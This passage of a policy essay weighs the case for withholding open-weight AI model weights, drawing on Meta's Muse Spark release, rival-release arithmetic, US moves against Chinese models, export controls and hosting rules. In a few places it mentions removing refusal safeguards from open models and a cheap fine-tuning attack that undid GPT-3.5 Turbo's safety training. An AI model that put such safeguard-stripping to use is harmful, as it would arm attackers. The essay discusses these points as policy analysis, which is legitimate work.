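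A government could make that comparison confidentially before a release. But MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

### Why Meta changed its mind about Muse Spark

Meta waited longer than Z.ai before releasing weights. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and in May called the model unsuitable for open release. On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version with added safety training, and said it had evaluated this version against its own thresholds for release.

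A developer can have good reasons for such a reversal. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes. By October, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both public, so an attacker who couldn't get Muse Spark had strong alternatives. Meta might have been right to refuse in May and to publish in October, even if it hadn't changed the model.

The added training is a weaker reason, depending on what worried Meta in May. If Muse Spark sometimes gave ordinary users harmful answers, more training could fix most of that. But refusal training would not have removed the model's knowledge of weapons or hacking, if that was the concern.

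*Beyond the Binary* criticizes Meta for publishing its Llama 4 models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. This time the company reported one. Meta was right to test again, because the model's training and its mode of release had both changed since May. But Meta itself wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and decided that the model had passed.

Outsiders can't repeat the May evaluation, because those weights remain private, and they can't tell from the October release alone whether Meta became willing to accept more risk. But a research group with enough computing power could still test the explanation that matters most for the public by removing the refusals from Muse Spark Open and GLM-5.3 and giving both models the same biology and hacking tests. If Muse Spark Open did no better, its release probably added little to those dangers, whatever the extra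 training achieved. If it did much better, Meta would need to explain why a removable safeguard was enough to change its decision.

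## Would limiting open-weight release reduce the risk?

Withholding a model's weights reduces the risk if few other developers can build an equally dangerous model, if the delay is long enough to matter, and if defenders use the time. In late 2026, a developer that withholds a model with hacking skills can usually expect to delay public access to those skills by a few months at most. The case for withholding would be stronger for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because defenses against a virus take years. Governments can also limit who may use models that are already public, but this reduces the risk less. In July 2026 the US government considered banning American companies from using Chinese models, but a ban would mainly have affected businesses that were not planning attacks.

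### The case for withholding some models

The argument for limits can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capabilities would allow the people who have them to cause grave harm.
2. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
3. Safeguards in the weights do not last against someone determined to remove them.
4. Withholding the weights would keep the capability from dangerous people for a useful time, and the harm this prevents would outweigh what everyone else loses.
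5. Developers should therefore not publish the weights of models with such capabilities.

People who make this argument often state only the first three premises. The conclusion also requires the fourth, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public.

Hardly anyone disputes that weights can't be recalled. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter published by Microsoft that is the technology industry's main defense of open weights, concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. The third premise, that guardrails can be removed, also has wide support. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called removing an open model's guardrails "trivial." Most of the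 disagreement is therefore about how grave the harm is and whether withholding weights would prevent it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about the harm in a post that same month. He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. But he doesn't conclude that developers should withhold open models as a class. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models to identify the dangerous ones.

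Ben Brooks argues for a higher standard of evidence in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. He also thinks regulators should consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how certain the risk estimate is. Writing in August 2025, he judged that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

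That judgment is out of date for hacking. AISI reported in December 2026 that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, and attackers have begun to use open models. The evidence is still thin for biology, so Brooks's objection has more force there, but waiting for stronger evidence is also riskier because the first clear evidence could be an outbreak. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. A company can do that with a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights, it can change only its next release.

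### If a rival will publish anyway

The most common objection to limiting release is that it accomplishes nothing because someone else will publish a similar model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), the security writer Uren describes the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as believing that nobody can now limit powerful hacking capabilities to benign users. RedMonk similarly doubts that bans or sanctions could reverse the spread of open models.

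As more developers reach the frontier, it becomes more likely that at least one will release a model that others would withhold. Suppose each developer that could build a certain model has an 80% chance of withholding it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them withhold it is 64% with two developers, 33% with five and 11% with ten. In 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta, Amazon and Mistral all published large models. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model.

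A dangerous model can do less harm if it arrives later. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model's weights would lead to ten extra break-ins at hospitals each month. Defenders who have the model can halve that number, but they need four months to find and fix the flaws. If the developer publishes now, attackers and defenders start at the same time. There are 40 extra break-ins in the first four months and 40 in the next eight, or 80 in the first year.

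Now suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months. The developer withholds its weights but gives hospitals' security teams access to the model as a service. If the teams use it, they finish their repairs just as the rival publishes, and the year ends with 40 break-ins instead of 80. If they don't, the same sequence of attacks and repairs starts four months later.

| What the developer does | When the rival publishes | Do defenders use the delay? | Break-ins in the first year | Break-ins prevented |
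|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | Makes no difference | There is no delay | 80 | 0 |
| Withholds | After two weeks | Yes | 75 | 5 |
| Withholds | After four months | No | 60 | 20 |
| Withholds | After four months | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Withholds | Not within the year | Makes no difference this year | 0 | 80 |

The developer can't know what its rival will do. If there is a 75% chance that the rival publishes after four months and a 25% chance that nobody publishes within the year, and defenders use the delay, withholding prevents 50 break-ins on average. Withholding therefore still has some value even when a rival will probably publish soon, though less than it would otherwise.

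Withholding also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Researchers can't study the weights, and companies can't run the model on their own computers. A rival's release ends these losses along with the protection. Legitimate users therefore go without an open model for four months if the rival publishes then, or for the whole year if nobody publishes. Withholding is most effective when the developer has no close rival, but that is also when users lose the most, so the developer still has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss.

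Each developer can also use the others as an excuse to publish its weights. Five developers may all publish even if each would prefer that nobody did, because each expects the other four to. A rule that applied to all of them could solve this, but a purely American rule would leave out Moonshot and Z.ai. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate to some extent on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because an engineered virus would threaten China too.

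### Do limits push use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can move a risk somewhere harder to see. People who lose legal access to a model may turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies or providers outside Western regulation. Authorities then know less about how people use AI, and misuse may not have fallen.

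Gomes cites evidence from other restrictions. Despite US export controls, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Both examples involve existing products that people could get from someone. They support the argument against banning the use of a published model, since a company that can't use Kimi K3 on an American cloud may find it on a less careful one. They are much less relevant to a developer that never publishes its weights. Nobody can get a private copy of those weights without stealing them, so people who want one have to use a weaker open model or a monitored service instead.

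Gomes's best response is that many countries have no good alternative to open weights. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Governments elsewhere must send their data abroad or run a downloaded model on ordinary servers. But as Gomes describes, those servers can run only small models. A limit on only frontier models would leave these available, though it could delay better small models, which developers often train on the output of large ones.

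Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent this, though the company can still cut off a customer who does it.

Whether limits on open-weight release push people toward unmonitored models depends partly on what they can use instead. Gomes expects fewer people to switch if governments combine restrictions with subsidized access to monitored cloud services, although those who want to avoid monitoring would still look elsewhere.

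### Do defenders and researchers need the weights?

The industry letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more outside researchers can find and fix flaws when models are open. The SANS Institute advises company security teams to keep an open-weight model on their own computers and test it before an emergency, because a closed model may refuse to analyze a real attack, as happened to Hugging Face.

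Developers of closed models answer that they can give defenders access without giving it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a program that offers approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman said OpenAI began limiting its hacking capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year to give them an advantage. Other companies then released open models only a few months behind. He warned that the next open model, due at the end of August, would probably accelerate the threat.

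Brockman's warning also supports the view that defenders can use a delay well. He asked ChatGPT to check his simple personal website, which had no obvious weak points, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in about an hour. A hospital with old scanners and several outside suppliers would need far longer, and someone would have to make sure the repairs didn't interrupt patient care. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare.

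Approved access works best for defenders whom the developer already knows. A large bank can apply in advance, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never hear of the program. Both can get open weights, but so can every attacker. Amodei rejects the letter's claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

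The answer probably differs by field, because software makers can send out a fix far faster than anyone can test, make and distribute a vaccine. For biology, Zuckerberg proposes limiting the production and distribution of dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. But some people may have lacked the skill, which a capable model could supply.

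Safety researchers have a better claim to the weights than most users, but structured access could meet many of their needs without making the weights public, as long as the developer doesn't use its control to exclude critics.

### Would closure concentrate power?

Brooks warns that keeping open models behind the frontier would create "digital feudalism," in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies and couldn't inspect or adapt them. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its data there, so it doesn't have to trust a provider's promise of privacy.

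Zuckerberg goes further and argues that safety depends on distributing power. He says one person with a superhuman AI lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superhuman hacking model could break into almost anything, but widespread access would help everyone secure their systems. He told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks other people raise (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

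The lawyer example works because each side can use its lawyer to answer the other's, and a judge enforces the result. Giving everyone the ability to make a virus wouldn't create the same balance, since one person's virus doesn't protect anyone from another's. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power, when people may also lose control of the systems themselves. Zuckerberg answers that many competing AI agents would keep one another in check. Competition might prevent any one system from dominating, but it wouldn't guarantee that people could control the group.

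Keeping weights closed still has the real drawback of concentrating power, as many people who worry about misuse acknowledge. Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But publishing weights doesn't distribute power evenly. A student can download Kimi K3 but probably can't afford the computers to run it. A restrictive license can also preserve some of the developer's control. Meta, for example, requires large companies to get its permission before deploying Muse Spark Open. Brooks acknowledges that commercial restrictions on frontier open models could create new kinds of dependence.

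Meta also has business reasons to favor openness. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company may be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta plans to give billions of people AI agents, mainly through free or cheap services that it would run itself. These would widen access to AI, but users would still depend on Meta.

Brooks's proposals leave room for agreement with Amodei. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document how they decided to publish. They differ mostly on who should have the final say over release. Brooks would leave it to the developer unless there were strong evidence of unacceptable risk, while Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that governments allow a model on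 the market only if it passes safety tests.

### The US proposal to ban Chinese models

US officials had considered restricting Chinese models well before Kimi K3. According to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would have largely cut off access for US companies without a license. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to avoid regulation stopped these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with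 Beijing.

K3's release in July revived the idea of a ban. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if Chinese developers had stolen American technology, but said the administration supported open-source models (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

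Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the industry letter on July 24. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the early signatories, Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 had signed by the end of the following week. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to spend more on computing power and shared training data for American developers. It also asked them to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

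Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei's post opposed the ban but proposed stricter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing. Reports disagree about how hard the closed developers had pushed for restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic urged restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can support limits on chips or distillation without wanting a ban on the models.

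Nearly everyone in the dispute stood to gain or lose money. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that companies such as Replit save money by building on them. Closed developers would benefit if their cheapest competitors disappeared. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

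Amodei's strongest argument against the ban, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests, is that banning use by American businesses would do little about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would have had much the same weakness as a restrictive license, since legitimate companies would have obeyed it while criminals kept their copies. It might have protected American companies from hidden flaws in Chinese models or reduced the Chinese developers' income, but those goals are separate from preventing attacks.

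The Decoder reports that the administration dropped the strongest options for now and turned to making American models more competitive. It did not rule those options out, and in September Lawfare described officials as still weighing the Entity List and liability for hosts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, though it describes bans on government purchases as part of a narrower response.

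In November, officials were discussing a milder measure than a ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that it uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The requirement might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would affect attackers even less than a ban would.

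The government's safety review of new American models has a different gap. An executive order from June lets officials examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before release if the company agrees. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported in August that the review would initially cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might be added later if they became much more capable. The initial review would therefore leave out open-weight models, even though developers can't withdraw them after release as they can closed ones.

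### Export controls and Chinese guidance

Export controls can stop a company from sending a product abroad, but published weights have no single exporter. Just Security notes that the Biden administration's export rule for model weights covered only closed models, and argues that controls on open ones would be easy to evade. American officials also have little direct legal control over a developer in Beijing that publishes its weights online.

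*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Such a control can be strong when a model is hosted. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order blocked foreign access but also cut off American users, whom it didn't cover, and it would not have worked on published weights.

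The US government could instead require American developers to get permission before publishing model weights. This requirement would apply while the developer still had the only copy, but it might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

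China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework gives developers guidance but does not ban open release, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 ended in August, before the framework was issued, so the framework does not explain it. If Chinese authorities required testing before release, they could limit Chinese open models more than any American rule on the models' use could, because they have jurisdiction over the developers.

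### Controls at other points

Besides allowing or forbidding publication, governments can act on the chips that train and run models, the companies that host or distribute them, and the systems that attackers target.

| Control | Whom it affects | What it can do about weights already published | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Developers and data centers that need advanced chips | Make the largest models harder to run or retrain | Smuggled chips and chips already sold |
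| Hosting rules | Companies that run models or rent out computers | Require hosts to check customers and stop abuse | Private copies and hosts abroad |
| Liability for distributors | Companies that sell modified models or products built on them | Make them pay for foreseeable harm | Anonymous users with no business to lose |
| Public defenses | Hospitals, software makers, laboratories and others at risk | Make attacks less likely to succeed, whatever model the attacker uses | Time, money and skilled staff |

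Chip controls have the most support among people who otherwise disagree. Amodei thinks they are the most direct way to keep China from building stronger models than the United States, and Zuckerberg also wants to continue them. But according to an essay in Lawfare, three years of increasingly strict controls didn't create a lasting lead, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. This shows that the controls can't be relied on to keep capable open models from appearing, though the gap might have closed faster without them.

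The US government extended these controls to remote access in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Without such a rule, a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad that it can't buy. The rule may slow the training of future models but can't affect copies of existing ones.

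Gomes proposes that future chips be able to prove what kind of work they are doing, and that the system limit the computing power available for unverified work. In principle, this could make it harder to retrain a published model for attacks. But older chips lack the feature, and Gomes acknowledges that verification would be difficult at large scale and could threaten civil liberties. A government able to detect dangerous training might also be able to monitor lawful research.

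Hosting rules can take effect sooner. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers overrate chip restrictions and should pay more attention to the point where people use AI, through cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. These rules work best for the largest models. Few people own computers that can run K3, so most need a host, which could check who they are. As smaller models become more capable, fewer people will need a host. Banning American clouds from offering Chinese models would have given up some of this control, since customers could have moved to hosts that American regulators can't supervise.

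Liability could give businesses a financial reason to be careful without requiring officials to inspect every product. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. A company that removed a model's refusals and sold the result would have to consider that cost, while an anonymous hobbyist who posted the same model for free probably wouldn't. Brooks warns that making the original developer liable for what strangers do with its weights would discourage open release, because the developer can't control or predict those uses. Liability for distributors avoids much of this problem because it applies to companies that choose how to offer or modify a model.

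Better public defenses are useful whether or not developers limit release, because they also protect against attacks that use closed models, stolen weights or no AI at all. Zuckerberg proposes that frontier developers lend engineers to the government and share unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can start repairing critical systems before release. Brooks adds that banks can block suspicious transactions and that suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

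These measures take time, and withholding a model's weights can mainly provide time. A four-month delay helps a hospital more if it has the money and staff to replace its vulnerable equipment than if it only receives another warning, in which case the delay helps little.
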